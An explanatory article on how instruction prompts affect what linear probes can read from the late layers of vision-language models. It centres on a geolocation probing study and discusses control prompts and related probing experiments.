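# How instruction prompts affect the information retained in late layers of vision-language models

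## How a vision-language model carries an image and an instruction to its answer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user can upload a holiday photo, type "Where is this photo?", and get a place name back. The typed text is the instruction, which tells the model what to do with the image. The model processes its input through a few dozen layers, and anyone with access to its weights can record the numbers each layer produces. Researchers use these recordings to try to determine what information about the photo remains in the late layers and whether the instruction affects it. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that a photo's location was hard to recover from the late layers of some models when the photo came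 without an instruction, and much easier to recover when the instruction asked for coordinates.

### From pixels to image tokens

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models (VLMs), divides a modern VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. LLaVA-1.5, an open model presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023), is a good example to follow because it has about the simplest design of this kind.

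LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder is CLIP, a network that learned from images paired with their captions. CLIP takes the photo at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 24 rows of 24 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. For each of these 576 patches, it outputs a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch of sky may already reflect the cathedral below it. A small two-layer network, the projector, then converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for words. That length is 5,120 numbers in the larger version of the model (*X-LLaVA*, 2024).

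Software splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. The model then puts the handful of text tokens after the 576 image tokens in a single sequence, and from here on the language model applies the same operations to both. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM from Alibaba, where the patch vectors enter the context just as word vectors do.

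Models differ in how many image tokens they produce and how many layers then process them. Qwen2.5-VL joins each group of four neighbouring patches into one token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), so a 448 by 448 pixel photo yields 256 tokens and a larger photo yields more. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that Google's Gemma 3 also produces 256 tokens, by averaging 4,096 patches down to a 16 by 16 grid.

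| Model | Image tokens per photo | Layers in the language model | Last third, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | 32 | 22–32 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 576 | 40 | 27–40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | varies with image size | 36 | 25–36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | varies with image size | 28 | 19–28 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 256 | 34 | 23–34 |

"Late layers" means roughly that last third. The same layer number can fall at different relative depths in different models, even within a family. The smaller Qwen model in the table has more layers than the 7B model, so layer 25 is the start of the last third in the smaller model but almost the end of the 7B model.

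### Hidden states, the residual stream and attention

Every layer of the language model updates the vector at every token. The vector for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out some normalisation steps:

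$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ is the output of the layer's attention module and $f$ is the output of its feed-forward module. Each layer adds both outputs to the old state, so the state after the last layer is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

The feed-forward module works on each token separately. Attention is the only part of the language model that passes information between tokens. It computes a query vector for the token it is updating, and a key vector and a value vector for each token that might supply information. The scaled dot product of the query and each key gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token receives each value in proportion to its weight. Each layer runs several of these calculations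 in parallel.

In causal attention, a token's hidden state can depend only on the token itself and those before it. When computing that state, the model adds minus infinity to the score of every later token before the softmax, which makes their weights zero.

The answer comes from the end of the sequence. The model multiplies the final token's state after the last layer by a large matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those into probabilities for the first word of the answer. It appends the chosen word to the input and runs again for the next. Nothing else that the last layer outputs enters the calculation. An image token's state after the last layer feeds into nothing at all, so whatever information a researcher finds there, the model has no way left to use it from that spot. (One layer earlier, attention can still fetch it.)

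### Why the order of image and instruction matters

LLaVA puts the image before the instruction. Because attention is causal, the image tokens cannot attend to the instruction, so their hidden states are the same at every layer whether the user asks about the country, the weather or the number of dogs. The instruction can affect only the hidden states of tokens that follow the image.

When the instruction comes before the image, however, the image tokens can draw on it. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) point out in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* that several VLMs do not allow this order. They chose two that do, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and found that a preceding instruction changed the image tokens in both. Two studies of "the effect of the instruction" can therefore examine different things if one puts the image first and the other puts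 the instruction first.

Llama 3.2 Vision departs from this design because its image never joins the token sequence. The encoder's output instead supplies keys and values to separate cross-attention layers, where the text tokens attend to it. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) contrasts this arrangement with LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer. The language model therefore contains no image tokens for researchers to examine, and image information enters it repeatedly at different depths. If a researcher can read the photo's location from a late layer of such a model, that information may have entered only a few layers earlier. Qwen3-VL departs from the design less sharply. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes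 a model that keeps image tokens in the sequence but also feeds features from several encoder layers into corresponding layers of the language model.

### Probes, interventions and the route through LLaVA

Researchers in this field mostly use two tools, linear probes and interventions. A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a property of the photo, such as its latitude, from the hidden states at one token and one layer. If it predicts well on photos outside its training set, the property is decodable at that token and layer. In an intervention, the researcher replaces a hidden state during a run, or adds a vector to it, and checks whether the answer changes.

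Song and colleagues used both, with the instruction placed first and simple images of coloured shapes. Their probe predicted from an object's image tokens whether the instruction concerned that object. Its accuracy was at chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late layers. With control texts that posed no question, it stayed at chance in every layer. They then averaged the difference between an object's states when the instruction concerned it and when it did not, and added that vector to another object's states. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this switched the answer in about 60% of counting questions and nearly always in the two other tasks, more often than a random vector of equal length did. So the model does use this information. However, the intervention covered 15 consecutive layers out of 28, so it cannot isolate the effect of the late layers.

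Zhang and colleagues instead intervened on the connections between tokens. They used a technique called attention knockout to stop one group of tokens from attending to another over nine neighbouring layers at a time. They then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They tested four LLaVA models on six types of question about everyday photos, with the image placed before the question, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly.

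In the 13B model, cutting the question tokens off from the image tokens did the most damage in roughly the first five layers, lowering the probability by about 60% on average. A second drop, of about 21%, appeared around layer 10 for four of the six question types. Cutting the final token off from the question hurt in the middle layers, by up to about 30% on questions such as whether a door is wood or metal. Cutting the final token off from the image made almost no difference. In these models, image information therefore mostly travels from the image tokens to the words of the question, and from there to the final token. The experiment doesn't show how far this holds for models outside the LLaVA family, or for answers longer than a word or short phrase. It also doesn't show what remains at the image tokens afterwards, since attention copies information without changing the source.

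### Three meanings of "where"

"Where is this photo?" is a question about geographic location, which can be written as latitude and longitude, while "Where is the dog?" is about position in the image. Papers use the word "spatial" for both. Locatelli and colleagues use it for places on the globe, while Song and colleagues' "spatial" task is about which shape is to the left of another.

An object's position in the image has to be measured separately, because a result about one property is poor evidence about another. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, divided each image into a 3 by 3 grid and trained probes to predict which cell held the object in question. On computer-generated scenes, even with the best layer for this task, the probes predicted the right cell only 28 to 37% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 11% for guessing. The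 same procedure identified the object's shape almost every time.

A third property is scene category, the kind of place a photo shows, such as a kitchen, a street or a beach. It is much harder to separate from geographic location than position in the image is. Locatelli and colleagues sorted their Flickr photos into 40 clusters by visual similarity, which is fairly close to scene category. Geographic location was consistently easier to predict for the clusters of streets and buildings than for close-ups of objects. Scene category also narrows down the location, since a beach with palm trees rules out most latitudes. A probe for latitude could therefore get part of its score from scene category alone, and if that score falls in the late layers, they may have lost information about scene category as much as about geography.

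### Retained, moved or used

Suppose a probe can recover a photo's location from a late layer when the model gets the instruction "Where is this photo?" but not when the model gets no instruction. Saying that the instruction preserved the information can mean at least three things, which require different evidence.

It can mean that the location stayed decodable at a token where it would otherwise have faded. Showing this requires comparing the same token with and without the instruction. In an image-first model, this effect cannot occur at the image tokens, because the instruction does not change them.

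It can also mean that the location became decodable at a token where it was not decodable before, typically the final one. In that case the instruction has caused the model to copy the information there, and "preserved" is misleading. The route that Zhang and colleagues traced makes this reading more likely for image-first models, but a researcher who probes only the final token cannot distinguish it from the previous reading.

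The claim may instead be that the location shapes the answer, which no probe can establish. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked three VLMs yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a blue sphere. Their probes recovered the sphere's material and, less reliably, the colours of other objects in the scene, although a correct "yes" requires none of this information. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the information, and it has to target the same token and layer as the probe if the two results are to support each other.

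### Why late layers might drop what the answer does not need

The usual reason for expecting a loss is the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. They defined the best representation of an input as one that keeps whatever helps to predict the target and discards the rest. Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky later proposed that deep networks approach this state during training, with successive layers discarding input information that does not help to predict the output. For the question about the blue sphere, the target is a single bit, and nearly everything else in the picture is unnecessary for predicting it.

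Zhang and colleagues converted the final token's state in the 13B LLaVA model into word probabilities after every layer, as if that layer were the last. Around the middle of the model, the probability of the correct answer in lower case rose from near zero to between 20 and 70%. Much of the change they observed after that was a switch to a capital letter. This makes it somewhat plausible that the late layers need little information from the image, since they may do little more than adjust the word's form.

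Residual connections make it harder for a model to lose information, as Fedzechkina and colleagues note in their review of the literature. Each layer only adds to the running sum, so information that entered early stays there until a later layer adds a term that cancels it, which happens only if training rewards it. Later additions can also make information unreadable to a linear probe without erasing it, so a falling probe score does not prove a bottleneck.

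They also raise the difficulty that a general-purpose model has no fixed target, since a user who asks about the sphere may ask about the cube next. The target is least fixed at image tokens that precede the instruction, because any question could follow them. By the final token, the model has already processed the instruction, so the target is narrow. If late layers discard anything, the final token is the place to look for it, and information about location should survive there if the instruction asks for it. With no instruction, the target is whatever text the model would produce next, and Locatelli and colleagues suspect that geography is not essential to that text.

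## The geolocation experiment: asking a model where a photo was taken

Locatelli and colleagues, who presented their study at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, originally wanted to know whether neural networks that process images learn geography without being trained for it. They added the request for coordinates later, because they suspected that location information faded in the late layers of some VLMs when the prompt didn't ask for it.

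### The models and the photos

The comparison was between networks that learned from images alone and networks that also learned from text. The image-only networks differ mainly in how they learned. ViT learned to sort labelled photos into categories, ViT-MAE to fill in hidden patches of an image, and DINOv2 to give similar outputs for different views of the same image. Web-SSL applies the methods of ViT-MAE and DINOv2 to a large collection of web images.

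Among the networks that learned from text, CLIP and its variant MetaCLIP match images with captions but cannot generate text. The VLMs are LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (3 and 7 billion), and Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion). The study covers both the pretrained version of Gemma 3 and the instruction-tuned version, which was trained further on instructions and good responses to them.

The photos came from Google Landmarks, a collection of pictures of tourist sites and other well-known places, and from a set of 4.2 million Flickr photos of much more ordinary subjects, such as people, food, cars, beaches and street corners. Locatelli and colleagues started with about 580,000 Google Landmarks pictures that had coordinates, chose one at random for each of 15,453 landmarks, and drew 5,000 from those. They sorted the Flickr photos into 40 clusters and drew 5,000 from each, for a total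 of 200,000.

Both sources contain far too many photos from Europe and North America. To reduce the imbalance, the team divided the globe into cells along administrative borders, merged cells that held too few photos, and took at most five photos from each cell. In the Flickr sample, the G7 countries' share fell from 57% to 44%, and Africa's rose from 1.6% to 3.7%. The balancing helped less with Landmarks, where it reduced the share of photos from big cities but still left about two-thirds of the photos from Europe. In such a sample, a probe that recognises only the continent already explains a good part of the variation in the coordinates.

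### What the probe reads

For each photo, the team ran the model once without generating text and saved the state of the last token after every layer. In a VLM, this included the layers of both the vision encoder and the language model. For image-only networks, they usually saved the state of a summary token that the network adds to the patches. They then trained a separate linear probe for each layer and each set of photos to predict latitude and longitude in degrees.

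The score is R², the share of the variance in the coordinates that the probe's predictions explain. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average coordinates for every photo, and a negative score means it does worse.

The table gives R² without an instruction for some of the models, each at the layer where that model did best overall. The Gemma figures are for the instruction-tuned versions.

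| Model | Learned from text | Landmarks | Flickr: streets | Flickr: objects | Average over all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant | no | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Web-SSL DINO-7B | no | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| CLIP-large | yes | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | yes | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | yes | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | yes | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
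| Gemma 3 4B | yes | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | yes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.42 |

The paper's main finding, and the reason for its title, is that the networks that learned from text have an advantage. The best evidence is a comparison between MetaCLIP and Web-SSL, because both were trained on the same collection of images and only MetaCLIP was also trained on the captions. A MetaCLIP model with 300 million parameters scored 0.70 on Landmarks, while the Web-SSL model with 7 billion scored 0.56.

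Flickr captions often name the country, so a model that had memorised captions might also recall the country without inferring it from the picture. Locatelli and colleagues therefore removed every photo whose caption contained a country name or coordinates, roughly 17,600 of the 200,000, and refitted the probes. No score fell by more than 0.025. This makes memorised captions an unlikely explanation for the advantage, although a model may still recognise a famous building because it was trained on hundreds of other photos of it.

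### Without an instruction, the score stalls or falls

In image-only networks such as ViT and DINOv2, a linear probe predicts a photo's location somewhat better with each layer, and R² is highest near the last layer.

In the VLMs, by contrast, R² rises up to a certain layer and then stops improving. In Gemma, it then falls throughout the later layers for every kind of photo, dropping below zero in the most extreme cases. R² falls less in LLaVA, and the decline begins where the image passes from the vision encoder into the language model.

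LLaVA's peak probably comes before its language model starts. In a follow-up analysis of individual dimensions, Locatelli and colleagues report that LLaVA's hidden states have 1,024 dimensions. That is the width of its CLIP encoder, and its language model uses much longer vectors. If they used the same best layer there as in the table, LLaVA's 0.75 on Landmarks comes from CLIP, and the language model made the location no easier to read at the last token. For the two Qwen models, the dimensions they report match the width of the language model.

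Locatelli and colleagues suggest that people who want to use a VLM's hidden states as input to their own geolocation system take them from the layers just after the image enters the language model, which did well across the VLMs. This is practical advice for photos given without text. But much of the late-layer result depends on the missing instruction, and most people who use a VLM do type something.

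Locatelli and colleagues take a score below zero to suggest that no linear mapping from the hidden states to the coordinates exists. But a score clearly below zero on new photos is partly a problem with the fit. The kind of probe they used penalizes large weights, so when it finds nothing useful, it should normally shrink towards guessing the average, which scores about zero. Gemma's late layers may well contain very little about location that a linear probe can read at this token, but the negative score doesn't show that the information is gone from the model.

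### With a question about coordinates, the late layers recover

The team ran the VLMs again, this time adding the prompt "Guess the latitude and longitude of this image" to each photo, along with a request to answer only with the coordinates. They probed the last token at every layer as before.

Gemma's score still fell, but much less steeply. LLaVA's score, which had fallen through the language model's layers, now rose. Qwen changed the most, with its R² on Landmarks reaching 0.88. Without an instruction, neither Qwen model in the table exceeded 0.75, so the question cut the unexplained variance roughly in half.

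In Qwen, R² rose well above its earlier peak. At least for this model, then, the question made the location easier to read from the last token than it was at any layer without the question. This is hard to describe as preservation, because R² should have leveled off near the earlier peak if the instruction had only stopped the late layers from discarding what the early layers had.

In LLaVA, the instruction usually follows the image, so the last token belongs to the text. Before the first language layer, that token's vector represents only the last piece of the question and is the same for every photo. A probe cannot use identical vectors to tell photos apart, so R² must start at about zero. It then rises as attention brings information about the photo to this token. LLaVA's rise in R² is therefore good evidence that location information reaches the last token, but weaker evidence that the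 question reversed a loss, because the falling and rising curves describe different tokens.

The wording of the question also makes a high score in the last layers less surprising. The answer is supposed to be a pair of coordinates and begins at the last token, so the model needs the latitude there or one or two tokens later. A probe that finds the latitude in the late layers may simply be detecting the answer shortly before the model writes it.

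### Five versions of the prompt

To find out whether any text would do, Locatelli and colleagues ran a comparison with five conditions, using only the Landmarks photos.

| Condition | Text that accompanies the photo | Same text for every photo | R² towards the late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no text | – | no clear gain |
| Random | 20 random tokens | no | no clear gain |
| Photo location | "Where is this photo?" | yes | higher |
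| City and country | a question about the country and city, to answer with names only | yes | higher |
| Coordinates | the request for latitude and longitude | yes | higher |

All three questions about location helped, and the more explicit ones had higher R² on average. Locatelli and colleagues present this ranking as a tendency across models, so any two questions could easily rank differently in a single model. Neither the random tokens nor the photo alone produced a clear gain across the layers.

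The two questions that don't ask for coordinates are more informative, because they weaken the idea that the probe is only decoding numbers the model is about to write.

Latitude and longitude became easier to predict when the model was asked "Where is this photo?", even though it would most likely answer with the name of a place. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) points out that a probe could produce good coordinates from the country alone. It would only need to learn one latitude and longitude for each country and place every photo at that country's centre. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that the model works out coordinates internally.

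### Two explanations for the effect

Locatelli and colleagues propose that the fall without an instruction occurs because the model gives geographic signals lower priority when no text requires them. They suggest that the recovery occurs because the text may help the model "retrieve and refine" the location from the image representations. They add that the model's textual and visual representations of geography may be entangled, so that a question about places activates both.

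The lower-priority explanation fits the results in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers text-only models given additional training on geography. In most settings, the error of probes predicting a described place's location fell towards the later layers and was lowest near the final one. So late layers don't necessarily lose the location, and they can be the best place to read it when a model's training makes geography important. The comparison is rough because the probes were small neural networks, which can also pick up information that a linear probe would miss, and the models never saw a photo.

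"Retrieve" could mean two things. The last token might collect visual clues from across the picture, such as vegetation in one corner and a road sign in another. Or the model might recognise the Eiffel Tower and then recall its location, which it learned mostly from text. Language models do have such knowledge. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the Llama 2 models only the names of almost 40,000 places, and linear probes recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.88 in the smallest model and 0.91 in the largest.

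Recall from text would plausibly explain Qwen's jump on Landmarks, where many photos show something with a name. It would be a less likely explanation for a similar jump on photos of anonymous streets. The five-way comparison includes only Landmarks, so it can't show whether recall is the cause. Repeating the comparison on the Flickr street photos would help, because they are about as easy to locate but seldom show a famous building.

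Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether a question changes what a probe can read, and they got nearly the opposite result. Putting the words "What is the latitude and longitude of" before each place name made little to no difference to R² in Llama 2. They had expected this, reasoning that a model does best to prepare each token for any question that might come later.

The experiments differ in two obvious ways. Gurnee and Tegmark always read the last token of the place name, with or without the question, while the token that Locatelli and colleagues read changes when they add a text. Also, a place name largely determines the location by itself, whereas a photo needs further processing, which a question might prompt. If the change of token accounts for most of the effect, the question matters much less than the curves suggest. The effect could instead be real but specific to images, if it comes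 from the extra processing. The published results are compatible with both explanations.

### What the design leaves open

Every fluent prompt in the experiment asks about location, so the improvement could come from asking about location or from giving the model a well-formed question of any kind. Including an unrelated question, such as "What colour is the sky in this photo?", would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

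The random tokens are a poor substitute for a fixed question because they differ from photo to photo. With a fixed question, all the variation at the last token comes from the image. Random tokens add variation unrelated to location, both at the last token and at every token between it and the image, and this is hard for the probe to filter out with only 5,000 photos. A low score could reflect that noise even if the model had brought just as much information to the last token. Gurnee and Tegmark were surprised by how much ten random tokens lowered their scores, even though they always probed the place name itself.

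The last token differs between the two conditions. Without text, it is the final image token or a marker that closes the image, depending on the model and the input format. With a question after the image, it is the end of the question or a marker that follows it. The two curves may therefore differ because of the change of token as well as the question. A question placed after the image cannot change the image tokens, so it cannot have restored anything that Gemma's late layers had lost at those tokens.

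**The probes test only for location.** Gemma's score falls for every kind of photo, but the cause may have little to do with geography. With no text to respond to, the late layers may mainly encode a generic opening word for the response. Colours, objects and scene category could then become harder to decode too, and "deprioritising geographic signals" would be too narrow a description. A second probe, such as one that distinguishes streets from beaches, would have shown whether information about location declines faster than other information.

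The geolocation experiment does not show that the model uses the late-layer information. The paper includes an intervention that swaps part of a hidden state between two photos, but it acts after the first layer and does not compare instructions.

**The VLMs are all small and have open weights.** The largest has 12 billion parameters. Probing requires access to hidden states, so only the companies that own closed models can run this experiment on them, and closed models are often much better at the task. In *Where on Earth?* (2025), a benchmark in which models locate photos and may search the web, Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 56% accuracy. The best open-weight model, GLM-4.5V, reached 35%, and most of the others stayed near the chance level of 18.5%.

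A stronger model's curves are hard to predict. Locatelli and colleagues found no clear relation between a VLM's size and its probe score, and their three VLM families each respond differently to the same question. A model that is better at geolocation might keep the location readable without being asked, or it might work out the location only when asked.

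## Choosing the instructions to compare

Compared with giving the model no text, asking "Where is this photo?" makes the input longer, adds well-formed language, gives the model a task, and makes location the subject of that task. Any of these changes could make the location easier to read from the late layers. Every fluent prompt that Locatelli and colleagues tested asked about location, so separating these explanations requires testing additional instructions.

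### A ladder of instructions for one photo

A researcher could pair the same street photo with each of these texts:

| Text | Example | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | – |
| Random tokens | the same ten random tokens for every photo | length |
| Plain statement | "The shop on the corner opens at nine." | well-formed language |
| Off-topic question | "What colour is the sky?" | a task |
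| Loosely related question | "What kind of place is this?" | a task that draws on some of the same visual clues |
| Request for the location | "What are the latitude and longitude of this photo?" | location as the subject of the task |

The row where R² rises is useful because the contents of the earlier rows are not enough to produce the effect, and anything the later rows add is not necessary for it.

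Suppose R² in a late layer is 0.30 without text and 0.70 when the prompt asks for the location. If the sky question also gives 0.70, any task produces the gain, and the effect has little to do with geography. If the sky question gives 0.30, having a task is not enough to raise R². A score of 0.45 would mean that 0.15 of the gain comes with any question and the other 0.25 depends on what the question is about.

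The table includes the plain statement because the sky question differs from random tokens in both grammar and task. Song and colleagues used texts without a question for a similar purpose in their instruction-first experiment.

Random tokens are a common control for length, but they can also lower R², as they did in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment. If random tokens lower R² and a plain statement does not, the statement may just be less disruptive, so it is worth comparing the statement with no text as well. Using the same random tokens for every photo removes one source of noise, and repeating the run with a few other strings helps show whether the result depends on the string chosen.

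The sky question is also not entirely neutral. Some parts of the world have more grey skies than others, so a model that looks at the sky picks up a little information about location. "Is this photo in focus?" is probably safer. The researcher can check any candidate question by trying to predict the coordinates from the model's answers to it. If the predictions work on new photos, the question isn't off-topic.

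Unlike the sky question, a request for coordinates also requires a pair of numbers as the answer. A closer match would be "Guess the height and width of the largest object in centimetres. Answer only with the pair." If R² stayed low with this request but rose with the request for coordinates, the numerical format alone could not explain the difference.

Results for the loosely related question, "What kind of place is this?", are the hardest to interpret, because scene category narrows down the location. If this question raises R² as much as the request for coordinates does, the probe may be predicting location from scene category. Repeating the comparison with only street photos would help test this, because scene category varies much less among them.

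### Changing the wording, the meaning or the answer format

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, changed the instruction in much smaller steps. They used dog photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and always asked the model to answer yes or no to "Does this image show an animal?" They kept only the photos for which the model gave a confident "yes", then trained a linear probe for each layer to predict the dog's breed from the last token. Because the question was the same for every photo, the text contained no information about the breed.

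For the test, they kept the probes fixed and changed the question that came with new photos:

- **Wording.** They replaced "image" with "picture", or "show" with "feature". The answer is still "yes".
- **Meaning.** They replaced "animal" with an unrelated word such as "plane", which makes the answer "no".
- **Answer format.** They asked for 1 or 0 instead of yes or no.

They counted only photos for which the model gave the expected answer to both the original and the changed question. Every input ended with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so they probed the same token in every condition.

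In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 language-model layers, they distinguished four stages:

| Layers | Accuracy with the changed questions | Yu and Lee's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | fairly stable | visual information enters the last token, whatever the wording |
| 5–11 | falls, even after a change of one word | the model combines the image with the words of the question |
| 12–15 | rises when only the answer format differs | the model settles on an answer |
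| 16–32 | recovers for new wording, stays low for new meaning, falls for the new format | the model prepares the answer in the required form |

The boundaries between the layer ranges are approximate, since replacing "show" with "feature" still lowered accuracy by about 40% at layer 13, within the range assigned to settling on an answer. The stability of layers 1 to 4 is also less impressive than it seems, because accuracy is only starting to climb in the first of these layers and has less room to fall.

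LLaVA-Next-LLaMA-3-8B showed nearly the same pattern, although it uses about four times as many image tokens and had different training data. Accuracy with the new answer format peaked in layers 10 to 15. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, accuracy held up under new wording only in layer 1, then stayed low through layer 10. With the new answer format, it rose steadily from layers 10 to 20. In layers 21 to 28, it recovered for new wording but not for new meaning.

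Yu and Lee plausibly attribute the shift to the architecture of the underlying language model, but Qwen2-VL also differs from the LLaVA models in its training data and image encoding, so a comparison with one Qwen model can't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, the last third of the layers in both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL falls almost entirely in the stage where the form of the answer matters. Two instructions that call for different kinds of answers can therefore produce different late-layer states even if the model has extracted the same information from the photo.

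### A failing probe does not mean missing information

These accuracy drops may not reflect a loss of information about the breed, because Yu and Lee did not retrain their probes for the changed questions.

Suppose that changing the question adds the same vector $c$ to the last token's state for every photo $x$:

$$h_{\text{new}}(x) = h_{\text{old}}(x) + c$$

A linear probe with weights $W$ and constant $b$ then gives the breeds these scores:

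$$W h_{\text{new}}(x) + b = W h_{\text{old}}(x) + b + Wc$$

The extra term $Wc$ is the same for every photo, but it raises the scores of some breeds more than others. If this term is large, the probe might label nearly every dog a poodle. The states would still distinguish the breeds as well as before, and a probe trained on the new states could cancel the extra term by adjusting $b$.

This kind of shift is likely in the late layers, because the last token's state there has to lead to "yes" after the original question and to "no" or "1" after a changed one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that late-layer states depend on the expected answer, but weak evidence about how much information about the breed they retain.

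To find out whether an instruction changes what is decodable, the researcher has to train and test a separate probe under each instruction. Applying a probe trained under one instruction to states produced under another tests whether the model encodes the property in the same way under both. If that probe fails but one trained under the second instruction succeeds, the model has kept the information in a different form. Subtracting each instruction's average state before applying the first probe would show how much of the failure comes from a constant shift.

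### In text-only models, relevant prompts do not always help

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, came closer to comparing the full ladder of instructions, though with text-only models. They expected a prompt relevant to a property to make that property easier to decode, and an irrelevant prompt to have no effect or make it harder to decode.

They tested BERT and RoBERTa, which learned to fill in missing words, and GPT-2, an early model that predicts the next word. The properties were whether a comment is toxic, whether a film review is positive, what a news article is about, and whether one sentence follows from another. For each of these four tasks, they wrote five prompts, such as "Is this a toxic comment?", and added them to the texts. They also tested five prompts of random words and the unchanged text, for a total of 26 conditions. The design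 is efficient because each task's prompts also serve as off-topic prompts for the other three.

For every condition, they trained a new linear classifier on the model's states. The table shows some results from the last layer, averaged over all tokens of the input. The toxicity scores are F1, which combines the share of toxic comments the classifier finds with the share of comments it flags that are toxic. The review scores are accuracy. All scores are percentages.

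| Model and texts | No prompt | Random words | Toxicity prompts | Sentiment prompts | Topic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, toxic comments | 60.65 | 61.11 | 61.55 | 61.57 | 61.09 |
| RoBERTa, toxic comments | 61.17 | 61.87 | 61.68 | 61.24 | 61.50 |
| GPT-2, toxic comments | 60.25 | 59.28 | 59.63 | 59.64 | 59.84 |
| BERT, film reviews | 86.90 | 87.07 | 87.05 | 87.28 | 86.95 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 90.73 | 90.51 | 90.17 | 90.48 | 90.53 |

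In BERT, asking about toxicity helped detect toxic comments, but asking about sentiment helped just as much, and random words gave about half the gain. In RoBERTa, random words did best on the same comments. In GPT-2, every kind of prompt lowered the score. The results on film reviews fit the hypothesis in BERT but not in RoBERTa, where the review without a prompt did best.

The benefit of relevant prompts looked more consistent on one difficult set of sentence pairs, where they scored highest with both BERT and RoBERTa. However, all the scores on that set were between 32 and 35%, close to the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three labels. On an easier set, BERT did best without a prompt.

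Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also checked whether the prompt's own tokens had distorted the averages. They repeated part of the experiment averaging only the tokens of the original text, and the scores changed little. In another test on the toxic comments, they computed separate vectors for the prompt and the comment and averaged the two, so that neither could influence the other inside the model. The differences between prompts almost disappeared, with BERT's last-layer scores all between 60.47 and 60.49, so the prompt has to act through attention to make any real difference. This matches the algebra above, because averaging in a fixed prompt vector shifts every comment by the same amount and a newly trained classifier can adjust for that shift.

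These results show that relevant prompts don't always improve representations, but they cast less doubt on the geolocation result. The models are small and weren't trained to follow instructions, and Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy warn that larger, instruction-tuned models may behave differently. The effects are also small, usually around one percentage point or less, whereas Qwen's R² on landmark photos was at least 0.08 higher with the request for coordinates than without text. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a gain that large is unlikely to be the same kind of small fluctuation. Geolocation tests still need an off-topic question, because without the sentiment prompts, BERT's result would have seemed to show that relevant prompts help.

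### Asking a language model for a location

Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that an explicit question made little or no difference in Llama 2 is closer in subject to the geolocation experiment. The finding held both for places around the world, where scores were already high, and for places in New York City, where even the largest model had an R² of only 0.36. The New York scores had room to rise, and a prompt that mentions the city ought to have helped, because many of these places have names that other cities use too, such as City Hall.

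They tried the same approach with dates, for example by asking when a book came out, and again saw little effect. Writing names in all capitals lowered the scores, though less than random tokens did. The only change that clearly helped was adding a full stop to a newspaper headline and reading its publication date from the full stop instead of the last word. The choice of token mattered more there than any question they asked, which strengthens the suspicion that the change of token explains some of the gain in the geolocation experiment.

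Like the models in the prompt-relevance study, the Llama 2 models were base models, not trained to follow instructions. This could explain why the question mattered so little. A base model has learned to continue text of all kinds, so it should be less likely to prepare an answer whenever a question appears. Comparing the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 could test this. If the gap between the off-topic question and the request for the location appears only in the tuned version, instruction tuning would be the likely cause.

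*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* uses much newer models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B). The researchers fine-tuned them on descriptions of places from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, such as "five-minute walk from the beach". They then gave each model a description, asked for the place's latitude and longitude, and wrote the start of the answer themselves, up to the words "is at". They read the hidden state at the point where the coordinates would begin.

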